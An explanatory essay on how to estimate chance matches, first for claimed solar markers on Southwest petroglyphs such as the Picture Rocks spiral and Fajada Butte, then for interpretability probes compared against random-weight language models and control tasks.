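The peaks at ±23.4° are also difficult to interpret, because they include declinations up to 2° on either side and the Sun never goes beyond ±23.4°. According to ScienceViews, this limit changes by only about a tenth of a degree in a thousand years, so the age of the carvings makes no real difference. An entry at 25° could be a solstice marker with a small measurement error, or it could come from a sightline through which no sunlight ever passes. For example, an edge 30° up in the east-north-east would need a Sun at a declination of about 34°. The Moon can reach 28.5°, but that does not explain a pattern of sunlight.

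If accidental matches can occur only at declinations the Sun reaches, then half of each solstice bin is excluded, and the background there should be about 3.3 entries instead of 6.6. This correction is probably too large, because a shadow that stops just short of a spiral's centre on the solstice would look like a match to most observers, even though it would reach the centre only at a declination beyond the Sun's range.

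| Background under the peaks | Accidents among 110 matches | False share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flat throughout | 20 | 18% |
| Flat, but halved at the solstices | 13 | 12% |
| In proportion to the Sun's days at each declination | 24 to 31 | 22% to 28% |

The range in the last row depends on how wide the bins are. The 25 or so entries between the peaks are too few to easily distinguish a flat background from one that rises gently towards the solstices, so the data do not firmly exclude any of the three. A false share of 18% is a reasonable central estimate, but it is not precise to the nearest percentage point.

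Sightlines beyond the Sun's limits could give a better estimate of the background. No carver could have used them to mark a solar date, so any that line up with the centre of a spiral do so by chance. They can therefore serve as null placements on the same rocks. A surveyor would have to measure them with instruments, because watching the light would never reveal them.

### A list of finds

*Chasing sunlight inside the growing field of archaeoastronomy* (Higginbottom, 2022) describes a 20-foot snake carved near Moab, Utah. Rory Tyler and some friends first visited it on an equinox, wondering whether the Sun would strike it in some special way. Nothing happened. Tyler returned on the summer solstice, and at about 11 a.m. the light formed an arrowhead on the snake's face. A database of solar markers would list the solstice match, but it would probably have no row for the equinox or for the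 days when nobody was there.

Lists of this kind also tend to omit the total number of panels or figures they were drawn from. Higginbottom mentions a Utah group that looked at hundreds of panels and found six with solar interactions, which is more informative than the six finds alone. Houston and Simonia (2015), in *Pictographs at Paint Rock, Texas*, describe twelve solar markers on a cliff with about 1,500 paintings, or fewer than one in a hundred. At the Prestons' background rate of 6%, 1,500 figures would produce about 90 accidental matches on any one date. The comparison is crude, since most of the paintings are not spirals or circles and nobody has watched them all, but it does show that twelve finds are not many for a cliff of that size.

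Houston and Simonia nevertheless see the large number of reported markers as a prima facie case for intention. They cite the Prestons' 109 examples, Fountain's 219 and more than 300 panels that another researcher documented in north-east Utah. But a long search also turns up more chance matches, so a total is weak evidence of intention without the number of carvings searched and the number of matches on other dates.

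Their evidence from individual paintings is better. In one panel at Paint Rock, the edge of the sunlight touches both feet of a human figure at the same moment on the equinox. On the day before and the day after, it visibly misses one foot. Such a strict criterion lowers p considerably if the searcher fixes it in advance, but here Kay Campbell noticed the alignment first, while leading a tour of the paintings in the spring of 1996. The daily change is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Sun's declination changes by 0.4° a day near the equinox, which would spoil an accidental alignment just as quickly.

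### The cross-quarter dates

Schaefer and Stamm derive a false share of 20% from Fountain's table. This is close to the Prestons' 18% but does not independently confirm it, because it depends on a different assumption. A list of finds has no reliable background to subtract, so Schaefer and Stamm have to decide which dates are false. They count every alignment away from the solstices and equinoxes as a false alarm.

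The decision matters most for the cross-quarter dates, which fall midway between a solstice and an equinox, in early February, May, August and November. The Sun's declination is then about 16° north or south. In 1983 the Prestons reported markers for the dates 45 days before and after the winter solstice, and the National Park Service's *Petrified Forest National Park Celebrates the Summer Solstice* (2011) still listed cross-quarter dates among the dates that solar calendars mark across the Southwest. Schaefer and Stamm call such claims "certainly wrong".

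The Prestons' histogram partly supports them. If people had commonly marked the cross-quarter dates, there should be peaks near ±16°. There are none, which is good evidence against a widespread custom. But against a background of 6.6 entries, a bin needs about 12 to stand out at the usual 5% level, so each of the two bins could contain four or five deliberate markers without showing a clear peak. The lack of peaks also means that a cross-quarter claim at any single site is weak without further evidence, such as a known ceremony on that date.

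Other dates may have had local importance. Houston and Simonia describe an extra mark on an equinox carving by the Sinagua, a people of prehistoric Arizona. The edge of the sunlight reaches the mark 30 days after the March equinox, around the time of the agave harvest. If the mark is deliberate, background subtraction would wrongly count it as an accident. Deliberate markers scattered across such dates would not form a peak, so they would make the estimated false share too high.

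Fountain's 20% has errors in both directions. Any genuine marker for another date inflates it. But it leaves out accidental matches on solstices and equinoxes, which the Prestons' background suggests are plentiful. It also misses accidental matches on ordinary days, when few people look. Its closeness to 18% therefore only weakly supports either number.

### Real places as controls in Utah

Steiner (2025), in *First Light on Archaic Petroglyphs in East-Central Utah as Solstice Markers*, compared places instead of dates to find a background. Steiner asked whether hunter-gatherers of the Archaic period, before farming reached the area, chose petroglyph sites from which they could watch the solstice Sun rise or set. This claim concerns the view from the carving and doesn't require light to touch the figure in any particular way.

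Steiner measured the low points in the horizon from each site and used Stellarium, a planetarium program, to model where the solstice Sun would appear. The first light of the winter solstice sunrise was visible from a significant number of the petroglyph sites. The other three events (winter sunset, summer sunrise and summer sunset) also lined up more often at petroglyph sites than at a control group of habitation sites and one activity site.

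The control sites serve as null placements. Unlike points scattered at random on a map, they are places people used, so they have the same local terrain as the petroglyph sites and at least some of the same practical limits on where people would go. If a fraction c of the control sites match by accident, and a larger fraction r of the petroglyph sites match, then accidents should account for at most about c/r of the petroglyph matches. If c were 10% and r were 25%, for example, that upper bound would be about 40%.

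That reasoning holds only if the two kinds of site are equally likely to match by accident, which is not obvious. People choose a place to live for water, shelter and level ground, while petroglyphs need a suitable rock face. If those faces tend to be in canyons with more jagged skylines, petroglyph sites will have more low points on the horizon and so more accidental alignments. The bias could also run the other way, because a family might choose a campsite for its view of the winter sunrise. Uncarved rock faces in the same canyons, with similar skylines, would make a closer control.

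## Picture Rocks: counting light wedges on bare rock

The Prestons took their measurements at carvings, so their background depends on where people chose to carve. A more direct estimate of chance would start from bare rock. In 2019 and 2020 Schaefer and Stamm took a step towards such an estimate at Picture Rocks, a small hill about 13 miles north-west of central Tucson. They watched the light on one carved spiral for half a year and also searched the hillside for wedges of light with no carving beneath them.

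Picture Rocks is the 45-foot hill with 146 carved panels. Old Pueblo Archaeology Center (2024), which leads tours there, reports over 400 individual petroglyphs. The Hohokam, who farmed the area from about AD 300 to 1450, made most of them. The spiral is 47 cm wide and 39 cm tall, is high on the western side, and probably dates from between 800 and 1300. On the summer solstice in 1997, a visitor from California showed its sun dagger to the writer Rita Winters. By 2019, pamphlets and tour guides described it as marking both solstices and the equinoxes.

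### Half a year of light on one spiral

Schaefer and Stamm filmed and photographed the spiral, and sketched the light about every two minutes. They considered the sketches the best guide to what a carver would have seen, because magnified video shows ripples in the rock that the naked eye can't see.

Two of the claimed wedges exist. On 20 March 2020, from 11:15 to 11:22 a.m., a wedge with a tip angle of about 30° lay to the lower right of the spiral's centre and pointed towards it. The tip touched the centre only just before the wedge merged with other patches of light. On 20 June a narrower wedge, of about 20°, shone on the spiral, and its right side touched the centre in its later stages. Schaefer and Stamm count both wedges, though one touches the centre with its tip and the other with its side.

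Each wedge comes through a different notch in the rock just above the panel. The summer notch is a gap between two boulders, 135 cm from the spiral's centre, and the equinox notch is about 100 cm away. As the Sun moves north, the light from each notch shifts to the right.

Neither wedge identifies a single day. The Sun's declination changes by 1.6° from 20 to 24 March, which should move a shadow by 100 cm × tan 1.6°, or 2.8 cm. But the light also moves from minute to minute, and the sketches from those two days look the same. The summer sketches from 27 May, 16 June and 20 June also look the same, so the summer wedge looks the same for at least 48 days a year.

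Wedges also appeared on dates that no one claims are significant. On 18 February one appeared at the upper left of the spiral at 11:08 and vanished by 11:14. On 29 February one appeared in what looked like the same place, although the Sun's declination had changed by 4°. Later that morning a rough triangle formed for a few minutes, with its tip about halfway between the spiral's centre and its edge. Light from the equinox notch crossed the panel from left to right between mid-February and the end of March, and light from the summer notch did the same between mid-April and the solstice. Schaefer and Stamm saw a wedge somewhere near the spiral on every date they recorded in these months. They admit that an observer anxious to find a sun dagger could have claimed any of them.

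Over those dates, the Sun's declination runs from about −12° to +23°, three-quarters of its full range. If any wedge near the spiral counted as a match, the chance match rate on this panel would be close to 1 throughout that range. If the wedge has to touch the centre, matches occur only on a few days around each equinox and for several weeks around the summer solstice. Neither result applies to the whole hillside, because someone may have chosen this panel for its notches.

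Schaefer and Stamm also checked for a "moon dagger" under a full Moon. They could not see the spiral that night, even with binoculars. They first detected moonlight on the panel 30 minutes after it arrived, when any wedge would already have disappeared.

### The missing winter wedge

On 16 December 2019, when the Sun was within about a tenth of a degree of its winter solstice declination, light first reached the area around the spiral at 10:41 and covered the panel by 11:15. The moving branches of a palo verde tree about 20 feet to the south shaded roughly half the panel. At 10:43 and 10:50, some of the light formed triangles that pointed vaguely at the centre of the spiral, but their edges were branch shadows. On the solstice, a paid tour group watched these shadows for about 15 minutes. Schaefer and Stamm often realised that branches dominated the pattern only when they replayed the video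 at high speed.

To get past the tree, they climbed to the spiral and held mirrors and cameras close to its centre to see the line of rocks over which the Sun rises. A notch in that skyline would let a wedge of light through whenever the Sun passed behind it. They found the equinox notch and the summer notch, but no notch on the stretch where the Sun appears in winter.

They concluded that the spiral has no sun dagger "of any description" from about the end of September to the start of March. This conclusion is too strong, because their own February wedges are from this period. A view from the centre shows only the light that can reach the centre, so it rules out a centred winter wedge but not one elsewhere on the spiral.

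Four years after the study, Old Pueblo Archaeology Center invited visitors to a winter solstice tour where, if the day was sunny, they could judge for themselves whether the spiral marked that date too. The center's notice for September 2026, *Autumn Equinox Tour*, lists "a solstice and equinox calendar marker" without specifying which solstice. If two dozen people look for a match among moving branch shadows with no agreed rule, they will probably find one.

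### A chipped notch

The best evidence that the equinox wedge was intentional is a small projection on the edge of the panel that someone seems to have chipped. Allen Dart, the archaeologist who surveyed the hill and leads the tours, noticed that the broken surface has less varnish than the rock around it and forms one side of the equinox notch. Dart argues that because the chipping produced a wedge, whoever did it must have wanted one, and Schaefer and Stamm agree. They think the carver placed the spiral for the summer solstice and then cut the notch for the equinox.

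This requires that a person made the break, and did so for the sake of the light. Both are plausible, but this hill has lost a lot of rock for other reasons. A newspaper complained in 1928 that people had broken off many of the carved rocks and carried some away. Thin sheets of rock also come loose naturally, and on this panel the loss of a flake about 2 cm thick removed the heads of four carved dancers. The thin varnish suggests that the break is fairly recent, but doesn't show that it happened in the carver's lifetime.

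The timing of the wedge adds some support. Suppose the break was an accident that sent a wedge across the centre on some date, with all the Sun's declinations equally likely. The chance of the Sun being within 2° of its equinox declination on that date is 4/46.8, or about 9%. Visitors would have found a winter solstice wedge just as impressive, and including that date raises the chance to 6/46.8, or 13%. If a deliberate carver would certainly have aimed for one of these dates, the timing favours design over accident by about eight to one. Clear tool marks would be better evidence because they would not depend on the date.

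### Nine wedges in one hour, five in another

Schaefer and Stamm looked for other wedges on the western half of the hill. Whenever they made a brief, casual search between February and May, they found a place where a spiral would have made a sun dagger that day. They give detailed counts for two days.

On 27 May Schaefer and Stamm searched "lackadaisically" from 11:00 to noon and photographed nine wedges. They could not get close enough to two of them to see what formed the edges. Another two lay between pairs of rock edges that met at an angle, so the light would not move as a sun dagger does. Four appeared where a moving shadow met the edge of a rock, and they thought a classic sun dagger was impossible there. That left one clean wedge, with a 20° tip, on a flat panel with room for a spiral. On 16 June they searched seriously at the same time of day and found five clean wedges on suitable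 panels.

The difference between one and five is probably due more to search effort than to the date. The Sun's declination differed by only 1.9° between the two days, which moves a wedge about 3 cm if its notch is a metre away, or 33 cm if it is 10 metres away. Some wedges from distant edges may have moved off a panel, but most of the five should have been on the hill on 27 May as well. A third search, with better access to the upper panels, might have found more than five.

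From these searches Schaefer and Stamm conclude that every hill and cliff can easily produce about one to five false alarms. But a match requires a carving as well as a wedge of light. The match is accidental if someone carved a figure there for another reason, and deliberate if a carver saw the light and put a spiral under it. The count therefore measures opportunities for both kinds of match.

It does show that making a sun dagger takes little work. Schaefer and Stamm estimate that one ordinary person could find a spot in an hour or less and finish the carving within a day. In 1983 The Christian Science Monitor reported Robert Preston's view that carvers must have watched a rock face for a long time before they began. If a day is enough, deliberate sun daggers could be common even among people who took only a mild interest in them.

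The observers in this study knew what a sun dagger looks like, searched for that shape, and imagined a spiral wherever they found it. They did not place any carvings at random, even on paper. In a null placement, the researcher fixes the point first and then waits to see whether the light reaches it.

The expected number of accidental hits depends on how densely the carvings cover the rock. Suppose the hill has 400 square metres of flat panel, so that its 400 or so carvings average one per square metre. Suppose also that the tip of each wedge travels 30 cm across the rock before it disappears. The tip passes within 1 cm of every point in an area of about 63 square centimetres, so five wedges would pass that close to the centres of 0.03 carvings on average. If a touch on any part of a carving counted, and every carving were as large as the spiral, the five wedges would hit about 1.4 carvings.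 One to five false alarms per hill is therefore a reasonable estimate for a heavily carved hill if any touch counts, but far too high if the tip must pass within 1 cm of a carving's centre.

### Can one carving mark two dates?

Schaefer and Stamm use a related argument to limit how many dates one carving can mark. Take a spot where a wedge touches the centre of a carving on one target date. On a second date the wedge must come through a different notch, and they assume that the positions of notches are unrelated. The chance that a wedge falls on the same spot on the second date is then roughly

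P = area of the petroglyph / area of all the flat panels on the hillside.

Schaefer and Stamm estimate from photographs of the hill that P is about 10⁻⁵. The chance that a carving works on two further dates is then P², or about 10⁻¹⁰. A carver who wanted a natural spot for two dates would have to examine about 100,000 spots that already worked for one of them, and carving two spirals would be far easier. Schaefer and Stamm make an exception for a carver who reshapes the rock, which is how they explain the two dates at Picture Rocks. They conclude that at least two of the four declinations claimed for the Fajada Butte site are accidental.

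A small P does not support that conclusion by itself. P is the probability of a second match by luck, so a smaller P means that accidental second matches are rarer. If P were 10⁻⁵ and a spiral clearly had a centred wedge on each of two dates, accident would be a less credible explanation than a chipped notch or an unusually patient carver. The argument also needs Schaefer and Stamm's point that many claimed second matches are off-centre or are not wedges at all. The probability of getting matches like these by luck is far higher than P, so accident explains them well.

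### Two football pitches of rock

The value of P also looks wrong for the formula. An oval 47 by 39 cm has an area of

π/4 × 0.47 × 0.39 ≈ 0.144 square metres,

and 0.144 divided by 10⁻⁵ is about 14,400. The hillside would need some 14,000 square metres of flat panel, the area of two football pitches. The hill is 45 feet high, or 13.7 metres, so a wall of that area running from its foot to its top would be more than a kilometre long. With 400 square metres of panel, the formula gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. It also allows for only one wedge, and with the five that Schaefer and Stamm found on 16 June the figure becomes 1.8 × 10⁻³, or 180 times their estimate. They say that an order of magnitude is accurate enough for their purpose and that P varies greatly between sites, but this is a difference of two orders of magnitude at the same site.

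Assuming that notches are unrelated also makes P too small. Notches cluster where an overhang has broken up, and a panel under smooth cliff may have none. If all the wedges on a hill fall on a tenth of its panel area, the average chance of a match stays the same, but a spot that already has one wedge is ten times as likely as the average spot to get another. The probability of matches on two further dates could then be a hundred times P². The Picture Rocks spiral has two notches within 135 cm of its centre, although one of them may be man-made.

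The Prestons' background implies a rate of about 6% per carving and date, far above even 1.8 × 10⁻³. According to ScienceViews, it is not uncommon for one petroglyph to interact with the light on both solstices. If the chance of a second date were one in 100,000, a survey of a few hundred carvings should contain no accidental case.

Most of the gap comes from the match criterion. The table gives the chance that a randomly placed spiral would match on one date. It uses the same invented hillside as before, with 400 square metres of panel and five wedges whose tips each travel 30 cm.

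| What counts as a match | Area that one wedge covers | Chance match rate p |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tip within 1 cm of the centre at one fixed moment | 3 cm² | 0.0004% |
| Tip passes within 1 cm of the centre at any moment | 63 cm² | 0.008% |
| Tip touches any part of the spiral at any moment | 2,700 cm² | 0.3% |
| Any shadow edge crosses the centre during the day | the whole panel | nearly 100% |

The last row needs no wedges, because a shadow edge must cross every point on a panel that passes from shade into sun. Schaefer and Stamm's 10⁻⁵ (0.001%) lies between the first two rows, so it may be about right for a strict rule, even though the area of a whole spiral was the wrong quantity to put into the formula.

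Under their loose criterion, the Prestons accepted much more than the tip of a wedge. On 27 May Schaefer and Stamm saw nine wedges for every one they accepted. Counting the rejected kinds too, in the same proportion, would raise the 0.3% in the third row to about 3%, and searching all day instead of for an hour would raise it further. The Prestons' peaks also extend 2° either side of each target, or 3.5 cm on the rock if the notch is a metre away.

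These corrections are rough, but they are large enough to close most of the gap between a few in 100,000 and a few in 100. The choice of rock may explain some of the rest. If carvers preferred sheltered panels under broken ledges, for shade or any other reason, more accidental wedges would fall on their carvings than on random points.

### Placing spirals at random

To count properly, the researchers would first map every flat panel on the hill that is large enough for a spiral and gets some direct sun. They would then pick random points on those panels, with more points on larger panels, and treat each point as the centre of an imaginary spiral. Fixed cameras could film the panels on the target dates, and software could add the spirals to the footage afterwards, so nobody would need to touch the rock.

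The researchers would have to write down the match criterion before anyone watched the film. They could start with the pattern that Schaefer and Stamm found when they reviewed solstice and equinox sun daggers across the Southwest: a long, thin triangle of light with a tip angle under 40° that touches the centre of the figure. They would still have to decide details such as how near to the centre counts as touching, how long the contact must last, and whether branches may form an edge. They would also have to decide whether the side of a wedge can make the contact, because the summer wedge at Picture Rocks might fail a rule that accepts only the tip.

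At least some of the dates need to be random too. Besides the solstices and an equinox, the researchers could film on days drawn evenly across the Sun's range of declinations. Random points should match about as often on those days as on the target dates. If they match more often on a solstice, either the scorers are favouring that date or some feature of the hill, such as the direction its panels face, is producing more matches then.

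Scorers should not know the date of a clip or whether its spiral is real. Schaefer and Stamm already redrew the light at Picture Rocks onto a standard outline of the spiral. Redrawing the light this way for every point would make real and imaginary carvings look alike, and two people could score each clip independently. The real carvings have to go through the same process, because a published sun dagger may not meet a rule written by someone other than its discoverer.

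If 6 of 600 random points match at the summer solstice, the estimate of p is 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.4% to 2.2%. If none match, p is probably below 0.5%. That bound would be informative about a loose rule, but confirming a figure like 10⁻⁵ would take about 300,000 points without a match.

Points on the same panel share notches, so they don't count as fully independent. With ten points on each of 60 panels and a correlation of 0.2 between points on the same panel, the 600 points carry as much information as

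600 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 214

independent ones. Using more panels, with one point on each, would be better than crowding points onto a few. Where that is impossible, the interval should come from resampling whole panels.

Researchers must also choose which rock to compare with the carvings. They could pick random points that match the real carvings in height, direction and ease of access, all of which affect the light. But if carvers chose a panel because of the notch above it, points drawn only from panels with similar notches would often line up with light wedges too, making the real carvings look ordinary. Reporting p both for all suitable panels and for the closely matched ones would show how much it depends on this choice.

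A researcher could do the same survey with less work by holding a wide-angle camera at each random point, photographing the skyline, and drawing the Sun's path for every date across the picture. One visit would then cover the whole year. Like the mirror check at Picture Rocks, this method would detect only light that reaches the centre.

### Running the count on a digital model

Software could place far more spirals than any field team. *A Digital Restoration of a Chacoan Calendrical Site*, by Sofaer, Price and colleagues, describes a 3D computer model of the slabs and spirals on Fajada Butte. The team built it because by 1989 visitors and erosion had shifted the middle slab, and the thin summer wedge had become a wide band of light. In 2005 they scanned the site with lasers, recording a point every centimetre on the cliff and every 5 mm on the slabs, with finer scans of the spirals and most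 of the shadow-casting edges. They then used measurements from photographs taken in 1984 to move the digital slabs back to where they had stood.

The program calculates the position of the Sun or Moon for any date and time and traces the shadows onto the rock. The team tested it against photographs taken on the days of the scan, and tested the restored version against photographs from 1978 to 1987. A user can resize or turn the spirals, move or reshape the slabs, and draw a new spiral.

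With some added code, that last tool could produce any number of null placements. A computer could simulate the light once a minute through a ten-hour day, or 600 images per date, and score every random spiral on the same images. The researcher would have to turn the written rule into code and check its scores against those of blind human scorers on a sample of clips. The researcher could also keep the real spirals where they are and move the slabs at random, which would show how often slabs that fell naturally produce as many matches as the real ones.

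The existing model covers the cliff only up to 5 metres above the slabs and 3 metres to either side, so a count made with it can show whether the spirals' position is unusual for that small area but not how often light meets carvings across the butte. The model also makes the summer wedge appear earlier than in the 1978 photographs. Sofaer and colleagues suspect that the lasers could not properly reach one narrow rock surface, or that the slabs had already settled slightly by 1984. A rule that depends on the exact minute would be unsafe until a new scan resolves this. The team's tests also used simulated parallel rays, which cast perfectly sharp shadows. The real Sun is about half a degree wide and blurs the shadow of an edge one metre away by about 9 mm, nearly as much as a 1 cm tolerance.

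Picture Rocks would need its own scan, preferably of the whole western side. A model built from the scan could leave out the palo verde tree to show whether any wedge, centred or not, falls on the spiral at the winter solstice. It could also be used to measure P, which so far is a guess. At one point per centimetre in each direction, 400 square metres of panel holds four million possible centres, and a computer could test them all. If 0.008% of them had a wedge at the centre on the summer solstice, as in the table, that would be about 320 points, and the fraction of those that also had one at the equinox would be P for that hill. The interval around P would have to come from scans of other hills, because 320 points lit through the same few notches are not independent.

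## Language models with random weights: probes that find concepts anyway

An interpretability researcher can, in seconds, replace a network's trained weights with random numbers and search for the same concept with the same method. Anything the search still finds can't be something the network learned. A similar test at Picture Rocks would require dropping the boulders again to see how often a new pile would throw a wedge of light across the spiral, which nobody can do.

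Maxime Méloux and three colleagues ran such searches for *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025, later revised) and found that a probe can do well on an untrained language model.

### The salmon and the film reviews

The title refers to the brain scan of a dead salmon in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009). Bennett and colleagues searched 8,064 voxels (small blocks of the scanned volume), and 16 passed an uncorrected threshold of p < 0.001. About eight would be expected to pass by chance, and smoothing the images makes false positives cluster. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 25%.

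For the equivalent in a network, Méloux and colleagues gave random weights to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averaged the activations over each sentence's words to get one vector per layer. They broke each layer's vectors into principal components, the directions along which the vectors vary most, and tested whether the components correlated with sentiment. Several did at p < 0.05. A simple probe trained on the same kind of vectors also classified held-out sentences better than chance.

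As with the salmon's voxels, some correlations will pass by chance when many are tested. If the search covered ten components in each of twelve layers, for example, it would make 120 tests, and about six would pass at the 5% level by chance. Méloux and colleagues note that a standard correction for multiple comparisons removes correlations like these, but not the harder cases that only a comparison with random networks exposes.

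The probe on a random BERT is a harder case because it should beat guessing on new reviews too, and correcting for the number of tests won't change that. A random BERT still gives each word its own vector, which stays fairly similar from one sentence to the next, so the average over a sentence is a scrambled record of its words. A linear probe can partly unscramble that record by finding a direction along which "awful" scores low and "wonderful" scores high. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers each, which gives the probe room to weight several hundred common words separately.

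This differs from a shadow that happens to cross a spiral, because the activations are connected to sentiment. But the connection comes from the words of the review, not from anything BERT learned.

### Comparing a network with random copies of itself

Méloux and colleagues propose a test that compares the trained network with random versions of itself. The researcher chooses a method and a score, such as a probe's accuracy on held-out sentences, and records the score for the trained network. The next step is to make B networks with the same architecture and fresh random weights, and to run the whole method on each, including training a new probe. The p-value is

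p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The ones added in the formula count the trained network as a member of the group. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to hold any rank among the B + 1 networks, and would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). The formula therefore never gives zero, and its false-positive rate stays at or below the chosen level however small B is.

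The number of random networks, B, limits how small the p-value can get. With B = 20, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. If even one random network does as well as the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095, so the trained network must beat all 20 to pass at the 5% level. With B = 100, the smallest value is 1/101, or 0.0099, and the trained network still passes if up to four random networks match it, since 5/101 is just under 0.05. A p-value of 0.001 would require 999 random networks.

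A researcher who tests every layer needs a larger B. BERT has twelve layers, so a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which is impossible unless B is at least 239. Comparing only the best layer of each network, as in the shortcut described earlier, brings the required B back down to 20.

Researchers had used random weights as a check before. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. Many saliency methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomized every weight. In many cases, an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, produced a very similar picture. The maps looked convincing because people also find edges salient.

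### Sentiment, parts of speech and places

Méloux and colleagues applied their test to three probing tasks, with B = 100 each time.

The sentiment test used 1,000 film-review sentences and the standard trained BERT. Every layer beat guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. At the usual 5% level, that means at least five of the 100 random networks did at least as well as the trained one at each layer. If beating guessing counts as a match, random networks apparently match most of the time, so the chance match rate is close to 1.

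BERT may still learn something about sentiment. The trained network's lead over the random ones grew in the later layers, though it never became significant. The test could also easily miss an advantage of two or three percentage points, because an accuracy of about 70% measured on 1,000 sentences has a standard error of 1.4 points. But the result undermines any claim based only on a probe doing better than chance on data like these.

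The second task was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Méloux and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found, and only those layers had significantly higher accuracy than the random networks. The other layers also contain plenty of information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the identity of the word ("the" is always an article) and survives a pass through random layers.

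For the third task, they probed Pythia-160M, a small language model with 160 million weights, for the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The score is R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts on held-out places. The vectors entering the first layer, before any processing by the network, gave an R² of about 0.45. With random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers their lead was about 25 times the spread among the random networks.

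The random networks in this task kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The 0.45 may therefore reflect a good deal of geographic information learned in training, along with clues in the spelling of names, such as "San" and "-ville". Testing more networks whose word vectors are also random would separate the two.

The lead of 25 standard deviations does not by itself show that the trained network added information. Random layers lose information, so a trained network that only kept its R² at 0.45 throughout would still beat 0.38 at the end. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model eventually encodes space beyond what its word vectors contain. To support that conclusion, the final layers have to exceed 0.45.

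### What each baseline can show

A probe that predicts a concept better than guessing from label frequencies shows that the activations contain some information about the concept, which may include information already present in the input. A random network has the same input and architecture, so a probe that does better on the trained network than on the random one shows that training made the information easier to read. A claim about what a model has learned therefore requires a comparison with the random network.

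When the input reveals much of the answer, training the model can improve a probe's score only a little. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), probes on a language model before any training scored 0.86 to 0.89 on tasks that involve comparing numbers, while probes fitted to shuffled labels stayed below 0.56. The untrained model could not compare numbers, but its activations differed from one number to another, so the probe could learn a value for each. The same numbers appeared in the probe's training and test data, so it could use those values on the test data too.

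*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) builds the random network into its measure of what training added. It studies semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom, and calculates

(frozen − random) / (full − random),

where "frozen" is the score with the pretrained layers held fixed, "random" is the score with random layers in their place, and "full" is the score of the fully trained model. The result is 0 if the pretrained layers do no better than random ones and 1 if they do as well as the full model.

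Different baselines can lead to different conclusions about the same probe, as in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026). The agent in this study is built on the language model Qwen3-32B and handles customer-service requests by calling software tools. The probe predicts whether the output of one call supplies an input to a later one. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random linked pair of calls above a random unlinked pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

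| What the probe reads | AUROC |
|---|---:|
| Activations of the trained model | 0.869 |
| The same activations with shuffled labels, best of 500 attempts | 0.565 |
| Activations of a copy with random weights | 0.755 |
| Five numbers describing the order of the calls | 0.792 |
| Call order, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |

The random copy did worse than five numbers about call order, though it easily beat shuffled labels. A researcher with only the shuffled-label baseline might have reported that the random copy represents the links between calls. The agent usually finds the user, then looks up their order, then changes or cancels it, so position alone predicts many of the links. The trained model beats guessing by 0.37 but beats the last row of the table by only 0.04. Sun and Kazakov give a 95% interval of 0.012 to 0.063 for the smaller lead, so it is probably real.

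They also report p < 0.0001 because none of the 500 shuffles matched the real score. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value the formula above can give is 1/501, or about 0.002. The finding still holds, but the stated p-value is at least 20 times too small.

### Random labels for every word

A researcher can also keep the network unchanged and randomise the labels. Shuffling labels among individual examples destroys every pattern, which makes the null task very hard. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) wanted a null task that a probe could learn by memorising. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. "Pizza" might be labelled a preposition every time it appears. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has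 to recognise each word and remember its tag.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe could learn almost any assignment of tags to words. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered real accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity.

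The control accuracy, 71.2% on random tags, measures how much the probe could have memorised. It does not mean that 71.2 of the 97.2 points on the real task are accidental, because on that task the probe may use grammar wherever grammar is easier to read than word identity.

Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with a version that kept its word vectors but replaced the layers above them with untrained ones. The control accuracies follow from their figures for the linear probe:

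| Layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Untrained | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on real tags, which suggests that training added almost nothing, but it has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang argue that word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% must be using something else, probably grammatical information that the layer computed. This is plausible, but a probe could tag most of a sentence without recognising every word, because common words make up much of any text. The second layer may make rare words harder to identify while leaving common ones easy to recognise.

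In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Tiago Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for a probe on a control task is therefore just to memorise each word's tag, which would fail on many real sentences.

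The two kinds of null can rank probes in opposite orders. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it look like the least selective of the probes. A comparison with random models gave the opposite ranking. Control tasks rely on the assumption that only the probe can learn the random labels, which is doubtful when the probe draws on the model's own ability to learn.

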